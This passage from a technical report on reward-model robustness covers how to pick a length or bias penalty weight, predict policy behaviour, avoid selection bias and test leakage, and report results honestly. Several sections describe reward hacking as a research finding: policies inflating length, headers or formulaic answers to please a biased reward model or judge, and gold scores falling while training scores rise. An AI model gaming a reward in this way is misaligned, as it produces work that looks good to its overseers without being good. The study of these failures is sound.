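| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

The benchmark identified the bad reward models, but it barely predicted policy performance among the nine that were well matched. Their benchmark scores spanned 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained on them spanned only 1.2, and the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The reward model with the highest scores on both the benchmark and best-of-16 improved the policy only from 54.1 to 54.5. It was built on Llama Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu family. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, which may contribute to the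 problem.

For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint (saved state of the policy) across several PPO settings. This could hide some differences, because a policy that improved and then collapsed would look as good as one that stayed stable.

Reward models that differ only in λ share a base model and training prompts, so a mismatch with the policy should affect them all similarly. The flat results among the good matches are more worrying, because they mean that a difference of a point or two in benchmark accuracy between neighbouring values of λ is unlikely to show which value will produce the better policy.

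### Which properties matter besides accuracy

According to Malik and colleagues' summary of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the result of training also depends on how much the scores vary among a policy's responses to the same prompt. If the scores hardly vary, they provide little training signal.

This complicates comparing values of λ, because a strong MMD penalty can shrink the scores. In the formula above, dividing every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten. A policy trained on shrunken scores changes less, so it picks up less length bias even if the reward model relies on length just as heavily relative to quality. To avoid mistaking this for robustness, a developer can rescale each candidate's scores to have the same spread on the initial policy's responses.

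*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write a rationale before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, the models' accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the performance of the policies trained on them, while a score that also checked the rationale had a correlation of 0.95. All the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, so accuracy barely distinguished the models, and the accuracies of reward models trained with different values of λ may be just as close. An ordinary reward model gives no rationale to check, so the nearest substitute is to test it on edits that change quality.

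How closely the test matches the reward model's intended use also matters. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark of individual users' preferences predicted best-of-n and PPO results on personalised tasks better than other benchmarks did.

### Forecasting the policy's first moves

Wang, Zhang and colleagues show how to predict some of a policy's behaviour before training it. They sample 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. For a feature $f$, such as length, the forecast is

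$$\text{change in average } f \approx \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big],$$

where $\Delta r$ is the new score minus the old one, the covariance is taken within each prompt, and $\kappa$ reflects how long training lasts. To study a penalty, the old model could be the one with λ = 0. The calculation needs no preference labels.

They tested this in 54 training runs with reward models altered to value headers, lists, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less. The covariance forecast got the direction right in all 20 cases where it was consistent across initial policies, and it explained 82% of the change in formatting and length after 200 steps. Another forecast, based on how far the score dropped when they deleted a feature from a response, explained 50% overall. For length alone it explained 7%, compared with 84% for the covariance forecast. When a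 reward model values headers, the longer responses that contain them can also score higher, and the deletion measurements do not capture this. Edits like those in bias-perturbed test sets can therefore understate the incentive that a policy faces.

Quality was harder to forecast. Wang, Zhang and colleagues predicted how the altered reward models would rank by how much each widened the gap between the original reward and a more trusted score. Their predicted ranking correlated with the actual one at 0.94 over steps 20 to 30, but at −0.77 over steps 160 to 200. The actual ranking had reversed by then, so stopping after 30 steps would have given the wrong order for later in training.

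The policies that moved furthest were those trained on reward models whose reward for headers had been cut, which is the kind of change an invariance penalty makes. A short trial run could therefore lead to a poor choice of λ. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In a follow-up test, policies again moved further after such a cut, but quality did not fall with distance. The original cuts also lowered the value of headers by at least 0.67 standard deviations of reward, from a starting value of about 0.17, so these reward models penalised headers instead of ignoring them. With reward models trained on more data, the early ranking held to step 200.

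### Choosing by a gold score

A gold score is a trusted measure of quality that is not part of the reward, such as the correctness of a final answer or the verdict of a stronger model. A developer can use one to choose λ by training a policy on each candidate reward model and keeping the λ whose policy has the highest gold score on held-out prompts. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that researchers seldom use people for this because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. It suggests comparing checkpoints in pairs and converting the win rates to Elo ratings.

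In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on rewards from a language model judge that checked responses against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company also graded the policy, giving a gold score. On medical questions, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points.

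Their remedy drops a random share of the criteria at each step, and a developer has to choose that share, much like λ. With their largest model on science questions, the best gold score during the run was 67.5% with nothing dropped and 69.8% with about half dropped. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the scores were 50.4% and 57.4%. Dropping about half helped mostly late in training, so a developer who compared only the peak scores would have missed most of the benefit.

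A widening gap is a useful warning, but choosing the setting with the smallest gap is a poor rule. In the medical runs with a mid-sized model, dropping 50% of criteria instead of 30% gave a slightly larger late gap (44.4 points versus 43.2) but a better gold score (26.2% versus 23.9%). A policy that never changed could also have a small gap. Gaps from different values of λ are comparable only if the reward models share a scale.

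A rising gold score can also hide a specific fault. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that robots' overall success rate rose during training while one kind of failure became more common. In a mathematics example from Yang and colleagues, GoalRM's policy answers a question correctly and then continues with an unrelated problem, which a check of the final answer doesn't penalise. A developer choosing λ should therefore track the cue, such as average length, alongside the gold score.

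### When the judge shares the bias

Most gold scores for open-ended writing come from another model, which may also be biased towards long answers. In the leftover-cue example, let the judge's score be $q + v\,s$. The bad trade changes this score by $10v - 0.5$, so the score falls only if $v$ is below 0.05. At $v = 0.1$, it rises by 0.5, the same as the reward model's score, so the two scores don't diverge. Choosing λ with such a judge would favour a weak penalty, for the same reason that ordinary validation does.

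Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a judge with a fixed bias can't make the gold score fall while the training score rises, because the bias shifts the judge's whole curve by a constant. That holds for a judge that always scores two points too high, but not for one that favors length, because its error grows as the responses get longer. Such a judge would tend to hide a decline, while one that penalizes length could show a decline that hadn't happened. The researchers accept that they can't rule out errors that change with the policy, and they look for other evidence in the criteria that the training judge over-credited and in the policy's increasingly formulaic responses.

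Using several judges helps only if their biases differ. Yang and colleagues had three language models compare the dialogue policies, and all three preferred CausalRM's policy to every competitor's. On out-of-distribution prompts, they disagreed about which policy came second by wins minus losses. It was GoalRM's according to Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, and InfoRM's according to Kimi-k2.5. Neighbouring values of λ could easily produce policies as close as these, so judges might disagree about them too. If all three judges favoured longer responses, their agreement would not guard against that bias.

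A developer can measure a judge's bias directly by testing it on the same edits to length and flattery as the reward model. Another option is to compare only responses of similar length. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, notes that length-controlled evaluation is already widespread.

### What a full search costs

Yang and colleagues needed 6.5 hours to train CausalRM on mathematics and 26.1 hours to train a policy on its reward, using one node (a single machine) with eight GPUs. Trying eight penalty weights with three random seeds each would mean training 24 reward models, which would take $24 \times 6.5 = 156$ node-hours. Training a policy on every reward model as well would bring the total to $24 \times 32.6 \approx 782$ node-hours, or almost 33 days on one node. The same search on their dialogue task would take 96 node-hours for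 the reward models alone and 631 with the policies included. Few developers will repeat this search for every new data set, although the length experiment in *Beyond Reward Hacking* trained 60 policies.

### Best-of-n as a cheaper check

Best-of-n sampling avoids most of this computation because every candidate reward model can use the same responses. With 500 prompts and 16 responses to each, a developer generates 8,000 responses and obtains their gold scores once. Each reward model then only has to score these responses, and the gold scores of the ones it ranks highest for each prompt show how well it selects. If this check and the tests on preference pairs narrowed eight weights to two, training policies for those two with three seeds would bring the total to about 313 node-hours.

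There is some theoretical support for the substitution. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) notes that, under certain assumptions, best-of-n approaches the ideal policy for a given drift penalty as $n$ grows. But best-of-n stays close to the initial policy. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), the KL divergence between them, the usual measure of distance, is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for $n$ = 16 and only 5.9 for $n$ = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true distance can be far smaller than this bound.

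In the leftover-cue example, suppose quality and cue vary independently between responses, each with a standard deviation of 1. Compared with picking the best of 16 by $q$ alone, picking by $q + 0.1\,s$ raises the average cue by about 0.18 and lowers average quality by less than 0.01. That loss is too small for any gold score to detect. The rise in the cue is about four standard errors with 500 prompts, so comparing the length of the selected responses with the average is much more sensitive. However, the selected responses may be longer because longer ones really are better. Neither the gold score nor the length comparison shows what happens when a policy learns to raise the cue by 10 units.

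A larger $n$ makes the test harder. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* describes theoretical work in which best-of-n also over-optimises a flawed reward when $n$ is large. The responses must also vary in quality, so Malik and colleagues had to use a weaker language model because stronger ones got too many of the 16 responses right.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot detect score shrinkage that can change policy training. Its results can also differ from PPO's for less obvious reasons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three reward models that did about equally well at best-of-n, using a larger reward model's scores as the gold standard. One was trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response, one was trained on the majority's choice, and one predicted the uncertainty of its own scores.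 Under PPO, the policies trained on the last two quickly got worse.

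## How should tuning and reporting be arranged so that the robustness figure is honest?

A developer should choose λ on one set of pairs and measure robustness on another set that had no influence on the choice. Reporting the winning candidate's accuracy on the first set as its robustness is an easy mistake to make, because part of its lead there is usually luck that won't carry over to new pairs.

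Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish which candidate looked best during a search from how well the whole procedure would do if someone reran it and used the result on fresh data. Anyone who plans to use a tuned reward model needs to know the second.

### How much too good the winner looks

Suppose every candidate reward model has a true accuracy of 75% and the developer tests each on 500 pairs. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/500}$, or about 1.9 points. The largest of 8 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.42, and the largest of 60 averages 2.32. On average, the top score will therefore overstate its model's true accuracy by about 2.8 points with 8 candidates and about 4.5 points with 60, even though all the candidates are equally accurate. Wang and colleagues' experiments included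 comparisons of both sizes.

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use a slightly cautious approximation of the bias. For $K$ candidates it is $\Phi^{-1}\big((K-0.5)/K\big)$ standard errors, which gives 3.0 and 4.6 points. They find that the bias grows quickly up to about ten candidates and more slowly after that. It matters little when one candidate is far ahead of the rest.

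These figures assume independent errors, but all the candidates are scored on the same 500 pairs. If the set contains many easy pairs, all the scores rise together, without helping one candidate beat another. When the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity in 66 image classifiers with an average accuracy of 75.6%. Two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. The table shows how such agreement would affect the example.

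| How often two candidates are both right or both wrong | Excess for the best of 8 | Excess for the best of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (independent errors) | 2.8 points | 4.5 points |
| 85% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Reward models that differ only in λ share a base model and training pairs, so they may agree even more than this, although a strong penalty can change many rankings. A developer can calculate the agreement from the candidates' scores.

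Agreement reduces the selection bias but not the sampling error, so an easy set of pairs still raises every candidate's score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports an extreme case with validation sets of 16 items, where the error in the starting program's score ranged from −30 to +7 points. Reporting the gain over λ = 0 on the same pairs removes most of this shared error. If two models agree on 95% of 500 pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1 point.

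Real leaderboards show a smaller bias than the simple calculation predicts. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 173 AI systems on 500 programming tasks and estimated that the top score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. If the systems had been equally good and their errors independent, the excess would have been nearly 5 points. Even so, the estimated bias was slightly larger than the median improvement in the top score in 2025, which was 0.8 points.

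To make their estimate, they repeatedly drew a smaller sample of tasks, ranked the systems again, and measured how far each winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all the tasks. They checked the method by ranking systems on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction is useful when no second test set exists, but it leaves some error and can't correct for a test set that represents the wrong conditions.

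Making several choices on the same data increases the bias. A developer who picks the best single model from eight λ values and three random seeds chooses among 24 candidates, with an excess of up to 3.8 points. Choosing a kernel width and a training checkpoint on the same pairs increases it further. Readers therefore need to know how many candidates there were. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how organisations could test many variants privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best. In its simulations, the expected top score rose with the number of private variants.

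### How much information leaks from the test data

A larger test set reduces the role of luck in tuning, but tuning on it still reveals what kind of shift to expect. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the combined advantage from luck and from knowing the shift. They divided collections of images into six domains, trained on three and tested on the other three. They defined leakage as test accuracy under oracle tuning, which chooses settings by test accuracy, minus test accuracy under ordinary in-distribution selection.

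They then required the oracle to choose one setting for two or three test domains at once. The leakage, in percentage points, fell each time:

| Collection and test domains | One domain at a time | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
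| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Some reduction is to be expected, since one setting for all three domains can't do better on average than the best setting for each. The equivalent for a reward model would be to choose one λ for length, flattery and list format together.

The leakage is small here because the domains differ in style or background and no planted cue reverses. The same subtraction gives 55 points for invariant risk minimization on Colored MNIST with the colour reversed. Tuning on the test data can therefore account for nearly all of the apparent robustness in the cases where a penalty matters most.

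### Less obvious routes

Test data can influence a choice even if nobody calculates a score. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues count it as leakage when researchers choose settings after looking at the test domain by eye. Suppose a developer reads the flattery pairs that a reward model got wrong, notices that many responses begin by praising the question, and adds such openings to the training data. The next score on those pairs no longer shows how the model handles an unfamiliar cue.

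Public benchmark scores leak information in the same way. A developer who picks a base model or a type of penalty because of its RewardBench score has used RewardBench for selection, even if λ came from other data. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that organisers could publish rankings without scores. This would leak less information, but readers couldn't tell a large lead from a trivial one.

A default taken from an earlier paper may also have been chosen using the same test. The fixed length deduction in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* came from the work that introduced FsfairX, one of the two reward models in the study. It raised FsfairX's accuracy on the remaining RewardBench pairs from 86.7% to 89.7%, but the other model's only from 89.0% to 89.1%. The default may simply have suited FsfairX. But if the earlier researchers had chosen it by RewardBench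 scores, the later study would have used a setting tuned on its own test, even if it did no such tuning itself.

Search ranges can also leak test information if someone has already narrowed them around values that did well on the test, as Yu and colleagues point out. They lowered their own range for the MMD penalty weight from 0.1–10 to 0.01–1 because the training loss would not otherwise fall, a problem they could detect without test data.

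Small design choices can also be made on the test data. Mucsányi and colleagues criticise a study that compared ways of dropping features during training by their accuracy on the test domains. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% with no dropping to 82.9% with the best method, which the study adopted. Lu and colleagues trained the decoder behind their on-topic score for eight epochs, or passes through the data, and kept the third because it was the most accurate at telling responses from stylistic rewrites on 300 pairs. They report that same accuracy, 87.7%, as their result, so it may be too high. The excess may be small, because neighbouring epochs probably make similar errors, but testing the chosen decoder on fresh pairs would have avoided the doubt.

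*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, is a better example. It chose checkpoints on a separate 5% of the prompts and ran all ten benchmarks only on the finished models, so the reported scores are honest. The choice of checkpoint could still be poor, because during reinforcement learning the study kept the one with the highest validation reward, which could favour a model that exploits faults in the reward.

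### When oracle tuning is legitimate

Oracle tuning, which selects λ on the target data, can show whether any good λ exists. If no candidate does well even then, a better selection rule can't help, and the problem lies in the penalty, the training data or the grid. If oracle tuning finds a much better candidate than ordinary validation does, the penalty can work and the developer needs a better way to choose its weight.

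Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle selection, which uses test-domain scores to choose settings, as an interim step for methods that don't yet have a selection rule. They ask researchers to label such results, state how they limited access to the test domain, and avoid comparing them with baselines tuned without that access. Their limit of 20 queries ruled out early stopping, since checking the test score throughout training would add many more. A low limit can also make an oracle result too pessimistic, because the search may miss a good setting.

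They also chose settings on 20% of the test domain's data and calculated the final accuracy on the other 80%. This removes the inflation that comes from picking the highest score, which may be high partly by luck, but keeps the advantage of knowing the shift. Yu and colleagues took the highest test accuracy directly, so their leakage figures include both effects. A reward-model study can split its target pairs the same way, and should give every baseline the same number of queries.

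As an alternative to a query limit, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention adding random noise to each accuracy before showing it to the researcher. The noise makes it harder to tune to chance features of the test set, but it also makes the reported accuracy less precise.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a developer has 20,000 preference pairs (an illustrative number), wants to penalise length, and has not used flattery in any earlier decision.

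1. Divide the pairs by prompt, with 16,000 for training, 2,000 for selection and 2,000 for the final test. Keeping each prompt in one set prevents closely related responses from appearing on both sides.
2. Before training, write down the grid, the seeds, the selection rule and the measures to report. The grid could be λ = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, with the same length bins, kernel width and batch size throughout. Three seeds for each value make 24 reward models.
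3. Make length edits and quality edits of the selection pairs. Make the same edits of the final pairs, plus flattery edits, and have people check a sample of each for unintended changes. No reward model sees the final set yet.
4. On the selection pairs, average the results over seeds and discard any λ whose reward still depends on length. A reasonable criterion is that the 95% interval for the correlation between the score difference and the length difference must lie within ±0.1. With 2,000 independent pairs, an observed correlation of up to about 0.056 passes. The correlation must take the form that matches how length and label became associated.
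5. Discard any λ for which the share of quality edits that move the reward in the right direction is more than 2 points below its value at λ = 0. Also discard any λ that makes the reward clearly more sensitive to length edits than λ = 0 does.
6. Among the remaining values, choose the one with the highest accuracy on length-balanced pairs. If several are within one standard error of the best, take the smallest λ.
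7. Only now score all 24 models on the final set. The choice of λ stays fixed whatever the results.
8. Train one policy on the chosen reward model, using a seed named in advance, and another on its λ = 0 counterpart for comparison. Rescale the rewards to the same spread first, then track length, flattery and a gold score.

With Yang and colleagues' timings for mathematics, this would take about 208 node-hours, compared with 782 for training a policy on every reward model.

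Near-ties can be common in small sets, so the rule in step 6 needs a way to handle them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* reports runs in which six to nine candidates tied for the best score on 16 items and the optimiser kept the first. Preferring the smallest λ makes sense because every remaining candidate has passed the length test, and a stronger penalty risks removing more information about quality.

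If the flattery edits show that the chosen model relies on flattery more than the λ = 0 model does, as in the earlier example of two correlated cues, the developer should report it. Changing λ in response may also be sensible, but flattery has then been used to choose λ, so an honest test needs fresh pairs and a third cue. Good results on flattery are only modest evidence about other cues.

The report should show results for every λ, including accuracy on the original pairs and how the reward changes under length, quality and flattery edits. It should also separate the pairs in which the preferred response is longer from those in which it is shorter, because opposite changes in the two groups can partly cancel out in the overall average. In the test of FsfairX just mentioned, the length deduction lowered accuracy on the first group from 95.1% to 93.5% and raised it on the second from 77.9%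 to 85.1%.

Naming the policy measures in advance matters for the same reason. When *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* used the other reward model to label training data for a Llama policy, the length deduction raised the policy's length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered its ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. A researcher who chose between these measures after seeing the results could report either a gain or a loss of about 7 points.

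Eight separate 95% intervals have more than a 5% chance of missing at least one true value. Widening each from 1.96 to 2.73 standard errors corrects for this. For an accuracy of 75% on 2,000 pairs, the interval becomes ±2.6 points instead of ±1.9. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues get joint intervals from a bootstrap that randomly reweights the test items, using the same weights for every candidate to preserve their shared errors. The intervals are valid only if the grid is fixed in advance.

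Their estimate of the tuned system's performance is less suitable here because it averages over a nearly even mixture of candidates, whereas the developer will use a single λ. The average gives more weight to higher-scoring candidates, but in the main experiments a candidate that scored 10 points higher got only about 11% more weight.

A developer can also redraw the selection pairs many times, apply the rule to each sample, and report how often it picks each λ. This needs no retraining. In the programming benchmark that Xu and colleagues analysed, the two tied leaders each came first in only about 30% of samples. Redrawing pairs doesn't show variation between seeds, so that needs to be reported separately.

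No published study has tested this whole sequence on reward models. The individual steps have different amounts of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Separate selection and final pairs | Split-half tests on 14 benchmarks by Xu and colleagues |
| λ = 0 in the grid | Sound in principle; Lawal and colleagues likewise included the default setting in every search |
| Dependence test before accuracy | Makar and colleagues' experiments with images |
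| Length-balanced selection | Experiments with faces and coloured digits |
| Quality-sensitivity check | InfoRM's poor results on answer edits in Yang and colleagues' tests; untested as a selection rule |
| Flattery as an untouched cue | Reasoning about side effects; untested as a protocol |
| Policy run | Very different policies from reward models with similar pair accuracy, in Yang and colleagues' tests |
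| The ±0.1 tolerance, the 2-point limit and the tie rule | Judgement |

### If no λ passes

The right response depends on which test the candidates failed. If the reward still depends on length at λ = 100, the grid may not go high enough, and the developer can extend it using only the selection set and report the extra candidates. If the intervals are too wide to fit within the tolerance, the developer needs more pairs. If length dependence disappears only when sensitivity to quality does too, a finer grid is unlikely to help, but the other form of the penalty or rebalancing the training pairs might.

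If no acceptable λ is found, the developer can report that rather than loosen the tolerance until something passes, which would defeat the purpose of fixing it in advance. The developer can then decide separately whether the λ = 0 model is good enough for a limited use, perhaps with a stronger penalty on policy drift or a cap on response length.

Lawal and colleagues treat abstaining as a legitimate outcome in their engineering tests. Under the hardest shift, one method gave no range for 85% of cases on average. The ranges from the 11 methods that never abstained contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time, against a target of 95%.

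### When new labels are worth buying

Before paying for labels, a developer can run the candidates on pairs of responses from the new policy and count how often they disagree. Two models that disagree on 3% of pairs can't differ in accuracy by more than 3 points, so labels would make little difference to the choice. If they disagree often, labels are more valuable, especially when the new responses are unlike anything in the training data, because Lawal and colleagues found that gains on source data are a poor guide there.

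The worked example with $d = q + w\,s$ gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose the cue reverses and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting that a fully invariant model, which gets 75% right, is better than a rival:

| Rival's reliance on the cue | Rival's accuracy | Pairs on which the two disagree | Random pairs to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ = 1.25 | 41% | 40% | about 20 |
| $w$ = 0.6 | 56% | 23% | about 40 |
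| $w$ = 0.1 | 72% | 4% | about 340 |

The smallest figures are approximate, and an exact test would need somewhat more pairs. Real models also disagree for reasons unrelated to the cue. If such reasons add 5 points of disagreement in the last row, the developer needs about 820 random pairs. But pairs on which the models agree don't help to decide between them, so the developer could label only the 70 or so on which they disagree.

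A few dozen labels can therefore rule out a λ that is far too weak, but choosing between neighbouring values may take more labels than it is worth. Similarly, Mucsányi and colleagues point out that when a cue and the correct feature always occur together in the training data, the data does not show which one to use, but a few examples that separate them can make the problem solvable.

New labels don't help if the annotators reward length for its own sake. The developer also needs a separate random sample to measure the reported accuracy, because the labels used to choose λ can't be reused for this, and a set made up of disagreements doesn't represent the new conditions anyway. With 300 pairs, an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about ±5 points.
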